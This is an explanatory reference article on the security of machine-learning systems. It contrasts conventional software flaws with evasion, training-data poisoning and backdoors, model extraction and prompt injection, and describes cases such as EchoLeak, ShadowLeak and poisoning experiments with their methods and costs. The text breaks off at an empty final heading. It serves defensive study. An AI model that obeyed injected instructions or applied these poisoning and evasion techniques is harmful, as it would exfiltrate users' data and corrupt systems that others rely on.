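# Security of machine-learning systems: conventional software weaknesses and weaknesses that come from learning

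## The parts of a machine-learning system and where its weaknesses come from

Machine learning produces software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. This fitting, called training, yields a model, which is a large set of numerical parameters that turn an input, such as the text of an email, into an output, such as a spam verdict or a drafted reply. To use a model, a company also needs code that feeds it inputs, servers to run it on, stored data, staff accounts, and people to maintain all of this. The model and these other parts together make up a machine-learning system.

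Attackers can break into a machine-learning system as they would into any other software, through a stolen password, an unpatched server or a careless supplier. They can also exploit the behaviour the model learned in training without breaching the software, for instance by wording a message so that a spam filter lets it through. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack, but they cover only attacks on the model.

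*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes the same distinction. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions. CAISI separates the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication or memory management, from those that come from the trained model inside them. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply, though engineers will have to adapt them.

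### A company assistant, part by part

A company's staff might use an assistant built on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The assistant searches mailboxes and the shared document store and answers questions about what it finds. It can also call tools to look up a calendar, open a web page or send a message. Incoming mail first passes through a spam filter, which is a second, much smaller trained model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe a deployed model as one component within a larger system. Something can go wrong in each of the other components too.

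The company trains its spam filter on messages that staff have marked as spam or harmless. An attacker who gets mislabelled messages into that collection can change what the filter learns. Changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves is called poisoning. A poisoned model may perform worse overall, or it may behave normally until a trigger appears. Smith and Ingram describe a 2017 case in which a poisoned classifier mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed-limit sign. Most organisations find it too hard and expensive to collect and label enough data themselves, so they rely on public or commercial datasets, which outsiders can tamper with.

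The company downloaded the language model's parameters from a public repository instead of training the model itself. Some common file formats for parameters can also carry program code, which runs on the company's machine when the file loads. Engineers often shrink such a model afterwards by storing each parameter with less precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this shrinking triggered behaviour that an attacker had planted.

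The model runs on a server that takes requests over the network. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a framework for testing agents by attacking them, gives the example of an insecure server that requires no authentication, so anyone who can reach it can use it.

Staff log in to the assistant with passwords. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists weak password policies and missing multi-factor authentication as software weaknesses. A stolen password is more useful to an intruder here than usual, because it also gives them a search tool that covers everything the employee is allowed to read.

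The code around the model includes a good deal that the company did not write. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index, the main public repository for Python code. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running models, kept a legitimate package of the same name in a separate index for its nightly (test) builds, but the installation program preferred the public index. Smith and Ingram recount that the attacker's version collected usernames, environment variables and files from the user's home directory and sent them out.

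A sender can also reword an advertisement until the spam filter scores it as harmless. Changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it is called evasion. The assistant is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because its language model receives text from strangers alongside the company's own instructions. Prompt injection is text that a language model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or message. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system in which a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

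The last parts of the system are its tools. Each tool's written description goes into the model's input so that the model can select the right one. A supplier can hide instructions in that description as easily as a candidate can in a CV. *Securing the AI Agent* treats this as manipulation through meaning, distinct from an infrastructure failure such as an open server.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) similarly groups the security problems that developers of AI projects reported into system and software, external tools, model, and data, and finds that the first two resemble traditional software security problems. Grouping by part is useful, but it does not identify the kind of weakness. A downloaded model file, for example, can contain hostile code or just the inert numbers that make up a poisoned model, and the two need quite different repairs.

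### Sorting an attack with two questions

A conventional vulnerability is a weakness in code, configuration, credentials or suppliers that would still exist if someone swapped the model for hand-written rules. An ML-specific vulnerability is a weakness in what the model learned or in how it treats input, and it remains when all the surrounding code works as written. The following test for telling them apart is this reference's own:

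1. Would the attack still work if hand-written rules took the model's place?
2. Would it still work if all code, configuration and access control were correct?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the attack uses a conventional vulnerability. If the answer to the second is yes, it uses an ML-specific one. If both answers are no, it is a combined attack that needs both kinds of weakness, so repairing either one stops it.

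| Attack | Works against hand-written rules? | Works if code, configuration and access control are correct? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider logs in with a leaked password | Yes | No | Conventional |
| A sender rewords a spam message to pass the filter | No | Yes | ML-specific |
| A model file runs hostile code when it loads | Yes | No | Conventional |
| An injected email makes the assistant send data out | No | No | Combined |

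The password row is the easiest if "correct" access control means that a leaked password alone is not enough to gain access, for example because login also requires a code from the employee's phone.

The table classes code injection through the model file as conventional because the parameters in the file play no part in the attack. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, instead lists code injection among eleven types of attack on AI systems. It also notes, however, that the attacker misuses an intended feature of the file format and that the attack works with any type of model. Another of the eleven is Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one area of a memory chip flips bits in the neighbouring area. Rowhammer also counts as conventional here because the fault is in the chip, even though the flipped bits may encode a model's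 parameters.

PoisonGPT was an attack on what a model had learned. In July 2023, according to DSIT, researchers at the firm Mithril Security altered an open language model so that it produced false information, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Software that refuses to run code from model files does not protect users from a model that gives false answers.

The spam row needs a qualification, because rewording also defeats hand-written lists of forbidden phrases. David C warns against relying on such lists to catch injected prompts, since an attacker can rephrase endlessly. The answer to the first question is therefore yes for rewording as a general tactic. The table's "no" applies to one particular message, whose words the sender chose because the trained filter happens to score them as harmless. A list of rules would have different gaps. A reader who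 finds this distinction too fine could attribute part of the weakness to filtering messages by their content, with or without a trained model.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a similar email attack, discovered by the research group Aim Labs, on a real assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider sent an email containing instructions. The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts, and Copilot followed the instructions, gathered internal data and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. Outlook or Teams then fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without anyone clicking. The attack worked partly because the model followed text that it should have treated as data, and partly because of weaknesses in the surrounding software. The code that removes suspicious links missed one way of writing them, and the list of permitted addresses included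 a Microsoft domain that the attacker could use as a relay. Hand-written rules for searching mail could not have followed instructions in a message, and a client that fetched no outside images would not have sent the data out. Microsoft has since fixed the fault and reported no known use of it against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

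The answer to the second question depends on what counts as "correct". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* discusses EchoLeak alongside ShadowLeak, a demonstration attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature with a Gmail account connected. A crafted email carried invisible instructions to find sensitive messages and visit an attacker's web address with their contents attached. The feature is meant to visit web pages, and each step (receiving mail, retrieving documents, opening a public page) looks legitimate on its own. If that set-up counts as correct, the answer is yes and the attack is purely ML-specific. The attack is a combined one if an assistant that reads mail from strangers should never have been allowed to open arbitrary web addresses.

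There is a good argument for the stricter reading. David C endorses a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a language model handles text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A company would not let a random correspondent use its internal tools, so an assistant should not have access to them while reading that correspondent's mail. The table applies this rule. A looser rule would classify more attacks as purely ML-specific, so anyone comparing counts of the two kinds needs to know which rule was used.

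The nearest official precedent for the test is the scheme in DSIT, which labels a vulnerability "AI" if it emerges only because of AI, "software" if it persists regardless of AI, and "AI/software" if it can arise with either. DSIT gives the "AI/software" label to late security patches and misconfigured cloud services because they can affect any component. This differs from the category of combined attacks, which need two separate weaknesses at once. DSIT also assesses each vulnerability independently, so its scheme doesn't cover chains like EchoLeak. Some of its labels are debatable. For example, it lists malicious insiders as an AI vulnerability, although a disloyal employee can also copy files from a company that doesn't use AI.

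The questions apply to the route an attacker takes, which the result alone doesn't reliably show. If the spam filter begins to pass obvious fraud, the failure looks the same from outside whether the senders found wording that it misclassifies or an intruder on the server edited its parameters or tampered with the library that prepares messages for it. Smith and Ingram describe both kinds of tampering and point out that an attacker with access to the machines can reach the same objectives as one who works through inputs.

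### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to attack a model depends partly on how much the attacker knows about it. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the design of the model. An attacker who also has the parameters can calculate which small change to an input will alter the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and typically can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For example, the attacker may know the design but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how well a system withstands the worst case.

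The company's choices affect which of these it faces. Its language model came from a public repository, so an attacker can download the same file and study it. The spam filter is private, so a spammer can only send messages and see which ones arrive.

Model extraction narrows this gap. The attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it, usually with a great many inputs, and can then experiment on the copy. Kiribuchi and colleagues therefore describe extraction as a stepping stone to evasion. An intruder who copies the parameter file from the server gets an equally good or better copy through a conventional attack, and reports of "model theft" can refer to either method.

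### What a network connection changes

Connecting a system to a network exposes its conventional flaws to remote attackers. Anyone on the internet can access a model server that is connected to it without authentication, but if the server's machine has no outside connection, an attacker must first get into the building or onto the local network.

Connections also affect how much harm a fooled model can do. If the assistant could only summarise a document that an employee pasted in, a successful injection would produce a bad summary. If the same model had access to a mailbox, a document store and a way to send messages, the injection could empty the mailbox. Smith and Ingram note that an agent with a database connection can execute database commands, and one with a terminal can run code. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. Adding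 connections may leave the model no easier to fool, but it increases the possible consequences and the number of strangers whose text reaches the model.

Cutting the network connection does much less to stop attacks that arrive through the model's ordinary input. A car's camera takes in whatever is on the road, so a sticker on a road sign can reach the model without touching any network. Vassilev and colleagues list well-known cases, including altered stop signs that image classifiers mistook for speed-limit signs and people who were misidentified in high-security settings because of their glasses. A primer for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that attacks that need little or no access to the victim's network are also less likely to be detected. Smith and Ingram caution that attack methods from the academic literature may fail in real-world conditions.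 Still, if the company in the example scans its post into the document store, a letter could carry an injected instruction to its assistant even when the assistant is off the internet.

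## How learning creates weaknesses that correct code does not remove

The code that runs a trained model mostly multiplies and adds numbers. It can do this correctly and still produce an answer the owner would never accept, because the answer depends on parameters that nobody wrote and that training selected for doing well on the training examples. Training sets no requirement for how the model handles inputs that rarely occur by accident but that an attacker can construct, and the model learns from planted examples as readily as from genuine ones. Evasion, poisoning, model extraction and prompt injection can therefore work against a system with correct code, though they differ in what the attacker must know and have access to.

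### Evasion

The simplest kind of trained classifier is linear. It describes each input as a list of d numbers, called features, and multiplies each one by a weight. It then adds the results and a constant b to get a score:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Suppose that a filter of this kind blocks every input with a positive score. An attacker wants to bring the score below zero, but can change each feature by at most a small amount ε, so that nobody notices. The best plan is to lower every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raise every feature that has a negative weight by ε. Each change reduces the score by ε times the size of that feature's weight, so the total reduction is

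ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

If a filter has 1,000 features with weights of size 0.1, shifting each feature by ε = 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.001 per feature, or 1.0 in total. An input that scored +0.5 then scores −0.5, and the filter lets it through.

If the attacker instead tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each feature by the same amount, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing the signs of the weights.

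Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this calculation to explain why image classifiers fail on pictures that look unchanged to people. When each feature can change by a fixed amount, the total effect grows with the number of features, and even a small photograph has many thousands. They tested a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range in the worst direction for the model, the error rate rose to 99%. A quarter is a large change, but people can still read the digits.

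A deep network passes its input through many layers, so its features have no fixed weights. For any particular input, however, it is possible to calculate how much the output would change if one feature rose slightly. Doing this for every feature gives the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the model's output most. Close to that input, the gradient does the job that the weights do in a linear model. It is also cheap to compute, because training a network already relies on the same kind of calculation. The method that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed takes a single step:

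x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

J measures the model's error, ∇ₓJ is the gradient of J with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The step therefore moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the error. One network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, changed its classification of a photograph when no value moved by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

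Later attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), the CSET primer mentioned earlier, demonstrates this on a photograph of a Georgetown University building, using published techniques and a free online processor. The classifier originally labeled the building a castle with 85.8% confidence. After the changes, which are hard to see, it labeled the building a triceratops with 99.9% confidence.

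Researchers disagree about why such inputs exist. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the nearly linear behaviour of networks, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) treats the linear account as one of several competing theories. The attack works whichever theory is right, but the answer affects how fundamental the weakness is. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can at least represent a function that resists small changes. Ordinary training does not optimise for this resistance.

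The formula fits images better than email because a spammer can't raise a word count by 0.01. The spammer has to swap whole words and keep the advertisement readable, which leaves far fewer possible changes. The aim is still to find the changes that lower the score most.

So far the attacker has had the model's parameters. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of model extraction, describes two ways to attack a model without them. One is to estimate the gradient from the model's answers. If the system returns scores, the attacker can submit an input, raise one feature slightly, submit it again and see how the score changed. Doing this for all d features takes d + 1 queries per step, or 1,001 for 1,000 features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker would have to settle for a rougher estimate.

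The other way is to extract a copy first, by training a substitute model on the target's answers. The attacker can compute the substitute's gradient, and inputs that fool the substitute often fool the target as well. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes such an attack, which used only the labels the target returned and succeeded against models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The attacker doesn't need to know what type of model the target is. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that misleading inputs carry over between model types, such as a neural network and a simpler classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to different models learning similar functions when trained for the same task.

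Both methods need answers from the target, and the spammer in the earlier example gets at most one label, blocked or delivered, for each message sent.

### Poisoning

The most studied form of poisoning is the kind that stays hidden until a trigger appears, which is called a backdoor.

To plant a backdoor in a language model, an attacker picks a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains and writes documents in which the unwanted output follows it. If the developer includes those documents in the training data, training adjusts the parameters so that the model is more likely to produce the unwanted output after the trigger. The clean documents do little to correct this because they don't contain the trigger, and the developer's tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor for the same reason.

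An attacker may be able to mislead a small model like the spam filter without supplying any false information. Lohn describes a way to do this to antivirus software that learns from experience. The attacker first distributes harmless code that resembles the planned malware, and the software learns that code with those features is safe. A spammer could similarly send harmless newsletters in a distinctive style for weeks, which staff would correctly mark as harmless, and then send fraudulent emails in the same style.

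#### How many documents it takes

In earlier experiments on language models, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, this would be an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

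According to Anthropic's account of the study, each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Such a backdoor could make a model useless for reading any web page that contains the phrase. The team chose it partly because they could measure it right after the model's initial training, without further training.

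One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for any model, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) so that the trigger made them comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success in fine-tuning too, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

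The result comes from a narrow set of experiments. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to teach and of little use to most attackers. When the team continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training data at all, rather than producing enough documents.

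#### Getting the documents in

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard it is for an attacker to get text into training data when they can only post comments on other people's websites. They used stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several large training sets. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the stored copies instead of posting live ones. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to discard poor or non-English pages. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13%, or roughly one success in 750 attempts.

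At that rate, an attacker needs nearly 200,000 attempts to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most attempts fail because the page has no comment section. On the same figures, an attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments. But the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page that has a comment section, so moderators and login requirements would raise the number.

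Other datasets may be cheaper to poison. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites research estimating that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, would cost around $60. The dataset's publishers distribute a list of web addresses, and users download the images themselves. An attacker can buy expired domains and put different images at the listed addresses.

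Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as that one brand is better than another. Rewriting might therefore remove the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested but still let through false statements in ordinary prose.

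#### Whether the backdoor lasts

The evidence on post-training is mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned documents were ordinary-looking technical texts that associated a certain kind of file path with a certain command. The researchers then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. Given 32 attempts at each request containing such a path, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the requests. When the trigger was instead a rare string planted in material the agent had to read, the figure was 10.5%. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests.

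This behaviour is much more dangerous than writing gibberish, but it took far more poisoned text. By the ratios Hu and colleagues give, 0.1% of the training text is about half a million documents. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, placing that many through web comments would take nearly 400 million attempts. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents scored lower, at 0.8%, so neither number is precise. The finding that 250 documents suffice should not be assumed to hold for backdoors of this kind.

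Two other studies found that clean training removes much of the effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. Graf and colleagues found that the brand preferences they had planted shrank after clean fine-tuning, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found a stronger effect in larger agents. Their smallest agent, with 600 million parameters, issued the command for 13.1% of requests that contained the file path, compared with 92.7% for the largest.

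These experiments planted different behaviours at different stages and measured them differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Together they show that post-training cleans some poisoned models but not others. The form of the poison may explain part of the difference. When Hu and colleagues replaced documents that stated the rule with sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the attack's success rate with the file path fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way, but not a learned "fact".

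An attacker who poisons data this way needs no access to the developer's computers and no knowledge of the model's design. The attack is slow and uncertain, because the attacker has to publish the documents before the developer collects data and can't control which ones the developer keeps. If the trigger is rare, the attacker must also get it into the finished model's input later. The file-path trigger avoids this step because the victim's own request contains it.

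### Model extraction

Every answer that a model gives reveals something about its parameters. If a linear model returns its score, an attacker can calculate the parameters exactly. A model with two features has three unknown numbers, w₁, w₂ and b, and three queries are enough to find them:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | What the attacker can work out |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.0 | b = −1.0 |
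| (1, 0) | 2.0 | w₁ = 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | w₂ = 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5 |

The attacker can now predict the score for any input without querying the model. For (2, 1), the score is 3.0 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 − 1.0 = 6.5.

A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so there are d + 1 unknowns. Each query gives one linear equation in them, and d + 1 equations are enough to solve for them all if no equation follows from the others. The all-zero input, plus one input for each feature with only that feature set to 1, always meets this condition. An attacker can therefore recover every weight of a filter with 1,000 features in 1,001 queries, and then use the signs of the weights in the evasion formula. Returning a probability p instead of the score doesn't help if the model uses the standard logistic formula, because the attacker can recover the score as ln(p / (1 − p)). Rounding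 the answers helps somewhat because it makes each equation less exact.

Returning only a label, such as "spam" or "harmless", makes the attack slower. A label shows which side of the boundary an input falls on, but not how far away it is. The attacker can still find a point on the boundary by starting with one input from each side, testing the point halfway between them, keeping the half in which the label changes, and repeating. Twenty repetitions locate the boundary to within about a millionth of the original distance. Each boundary point x satisfies w·x + b = 0, so d suitable points determine the weights w and the constant b up to a common scale, which has no effect on the labels. For 1,000 features, this takes about 20,000 queries, about 20 times as many as with scores, and the result is approximate. The attack assumes that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values, which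 is easier with numbers in a form than with the words of an email.

For a deep network there is no such fixed number of queries, because its parameters combine through many non-linear layers and its answers no longer give linear equations. A large model also has billions of unknown parameters. It may not even be possible to identify the original parameters from the answers. If two units in the same layer swap places along with all their connections, the network gives exactly the same answers, so no set of queries could show which arrangement the owner has.

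Attackers on large models therefore usually try to copy the model's behaviour rather than its parameters, by training a substitute as an evader does. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers that propose ways to do this, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers. Those 47 differ widely in what the attacker needs. Some methods assume images from the same source as the target's training data, some use related or unrelated images, and some generate their own inputs and need no real data. Many need only labels from the target, so withholding scores makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. An attack can take hundreds of thousands of queries or more. Starting from a publicly available model that already recognises similar images can help the attacker.

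Whether a copy of a model is good enough depends on its purpose. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish accuracy, how well the copy does the original task, from fidelity, how often it gives the same answer as the target, mistakes included. A third measure, transferability, is how often an input that fools the copy also fools the target. A competitor who wants a free product needs accuracy, but someone trying to evade the target can use a mediocre copy if the target shares its weaknesses.

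The published results are hard to compare. Few of the papers on image classifiers state clearly what they assume about the attacker, and Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with each other. They consider work on other kinds of model, including large language models, too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it. Although the arithmetic for linear models is certain, there is no comparable rule for how much is needed to copy a modern language model.

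The review leaves out attacks that can reveal a model's exact design by measuring the computer's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions while the model runs. These attacks exploit a mainly conventional weakness under the two-question test in the previous section, because a program of hand-written rules would also leak information through the same hardware.

Queries can also expose the training data. Lohn gives the example of a company whose model diagnoses patients from their answers to a questionnaire. Even if the company deleted every patient record after training, an attacker might still learn from the model's outputs whose records the company had used.

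### Prompt injection and why it differs from SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a problem that programmers have already solved. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, such as one that looks up a customer by name. A visitor can type a quotation mark that closes the quoted name, then add SQL of their own. Nothing in the command marks where the programmer's text ends and the visitor's begins, so the database runs all of it.

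The standard remedy is the parameterised query. The program first sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database interprets it. The typed text arrives separately and fills the slot as a value, so the database may search for it but will not run it as a command. This protection holds for every possible input.

A language model has no separate slot for data. When the company's assistant answers a question about an email, its input is a single sequence of tokens that contains the company's instructions, the employee's question and the text of the email. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, given everything before it. David C stresses that current models do not distinguish between data and instructions at any point. An instruction works only because training has made suitable text likely to follow it, and a sentence in the email can have the same effect.

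Developers can put markers around the email to show that it is data, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence. They make the model less likely to follow an instruction inside them, but they can't rule it out. David C takes the same view of training models to prioritize the developer's instructions, and of software that tries to detect injected text. In his view, all of these are attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

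David C proposes treating a language model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a program that has more privileges than the person making a request and can be tricked into using them on that person's behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage a confused model can do.

He writes that prompt injection *may* never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is, and his argument is about current models. It doesn't rule out that someone might one day design a model that takes in instructions and documents through separate channels. It does show that a company using today's models can't get the equivalent of a parameterised query by writing its own code more carefully.

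The attacker needs very little access, since an email or a CV is enough to deliver an indirect injection. The attacker can write the text in plain English and doesn't need the model's parameters or gradients. Knowing which tools the assistant has would help, and David C expects most attackers to need repeated attempts to refine their wording. Those attempts can leave traces, such as failed calls to the assistant's tools, which a company will notice only if it keeps logs and reads them.

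According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few protected them. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software without designing for prompt injection.

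## The argument that attackers will use conventional weaknesses first

An ML-specific vulnerability does harm only if someone exploits it, and attackers may find conventional software weaknesses easier to attack. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier argued that they usually will, and he expected most attacks on machine-learning systems to go through the ordinary software around the model.

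### Schneier's comparison with cryptography

Schneier points out that a model depends on ordinary computers and networks, which have their usual flaws. Encryption is in a similar position. Researchers have spent decades looking for ways to break ciphers and have broken some that once seemed secure. Yet outside special cases, people who want to read encrypted messages attack the software, hardware and people around a cipher, which are much weaker than its mathematics. According to Schneier, this is true even of ciphers that academics regard as broken, because breaking the mathematics repeatedly and at scale is still harder than breaking into the computer.

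Schneier applies the same reasoning to models. An attacker who wants a stop sign classified as a speed limit could break into the system and switch the labels "stop" and "45 mi/h" instead of putting stickers on the sign. The model would recognise signs as well as before, but the system would give these two the wrong names without detecting the error. Schneier calls this far easier than designing stickers, and it would work even on a model that no sticker could fool. Similarly, he thinks a model that can be extracted through careful queries is at greater risk from someone hacking the computer that stores it than from the queries.

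Switching labels is a conventional attack under the two-question test, since an intruder could do the same to hand-written rules. Whether it is easier than putting a sticker on a sign depends on what access the attacker already has, because it requires getting into the car's software or the manufacturer's, while a sticker only requires reaching the sign. A sticker affects one sign and whichever passing cars it fools, but switched labels make the hacked car mislabel every stop sign it meets, so its driver would probably notice quickly.

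Schneier qualifies the argument himself. An attacker who queries a model is using it as its owner intended, which is much safer than breaking into a network. Querying may also scale better, because hackers have to deal with their targets one at a time. He sees this limit on hacking as the real value of strong encryption, because an agency that could break a cipher could read everyone's traffic in bulk, while one that has to hack individual computers must choose its targets. Good security for models would likewise deny attackers a safe, easily repeated method.

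He also concedes that the analogy "only goes so far", because machine learning is nowhere near as mathematically sound as cryptography. This seriously weakens the argument. Attackers go around a good cipher because it is hard to break, but a single gradient step can fool an undefended classifier, and an injected prompt can be one sentence of plain English. Schneier expected the security of models to improve, and wrote that "from then on" the weakest link would be the surrounding software. That improvement may not come for prompt injection, if David C is right that such attacks may never be fully preventable. The essay is also a forecast, and contains no counts of attacks that could show which route attackers were taking in 2020.

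### The argument as a calculation

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, put the argument in economic terms. Any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a defence can only make it more expensive, and a real attacker will choose the cheaper way to reach the objective. Cost alone doesn't settle the choice, however, if the routes differ in their chance of success or in what they yield. A fuller version compares expected gains:

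expected gain = p × V − c

Here p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of the attempt, which the attacker pays whether or not it works. The attacker chooses the route with the highest expected gain and does nothing if every route has an expected loss. A more competent attacker has a lower c and a higher p.

The following examples use invented numbers. In the first, a thief wants a model worth $100,000 and can either break in and copy it or extract a poorer copy through queries. In the second, a spammer expects to earn $1,000 from a campaign and can either reword the messages or break into the mail provider.

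| Goal | Route | p | V | c | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a model | Break in | 0.2 | $100,000 | $5,000 | +$15,000 |
| Steal a model | Extract a copy | 0.5 | $30,000 | $20,000 | −$5,000 |
| Deliver spam | Reword the messages | 0.3 | $1,000 | $50 | +$250 |
| Deliver spam | Break into the mail provider | 0.001 | $1,000 | $50,000 | −$49,999 |

The thief should break in, as Schneier would predict. Breaking in gains $15,000, which extraction could match only if it cost nothing. The ranking changes if the company secures its servers. Suppose this cuts the break-in's chance of success to 0.04, so that the thief would lose $1,000 on average by breaking in. A thief who can extract a copy for $12,000 would still gain $3,000.

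The spammer would do better to reword the message than to break in. Even if greater skill made the break-in 100 times as likely to succeed and cut its cost to a hundredth, the spammer would still lose $400. One small campaign can't cover the cost of a break-in, but an intruder who used the same access to deliver hundreds of campaigns might make a profit. The preferred route therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as on skill.

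The cost c can include Schneier's point about safety. If the break-in carries a 5% risk of arrest, and the thief counts an arrest as a $200,000 loss, the cost of the break-in rises by $10,000 and its expected gain falls from $15,000 to $5,000.

His point about scale depends on the number of victims. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a formula from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, in which an attack is worth the profit per exploit times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. The attacker pays that cost only once. A wording that passes a widely sold spam filter can reach all of that filter's customers, and an attacker can likewise reuse an exploit for widely used software. Carlini and colleagues argue that if language models make flaws much cheaper to find, thousands of niche programs will become worth attacking. That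 would make conventional routes more attractive against targets that were previously too small to justify the effort.

### What attackers already have

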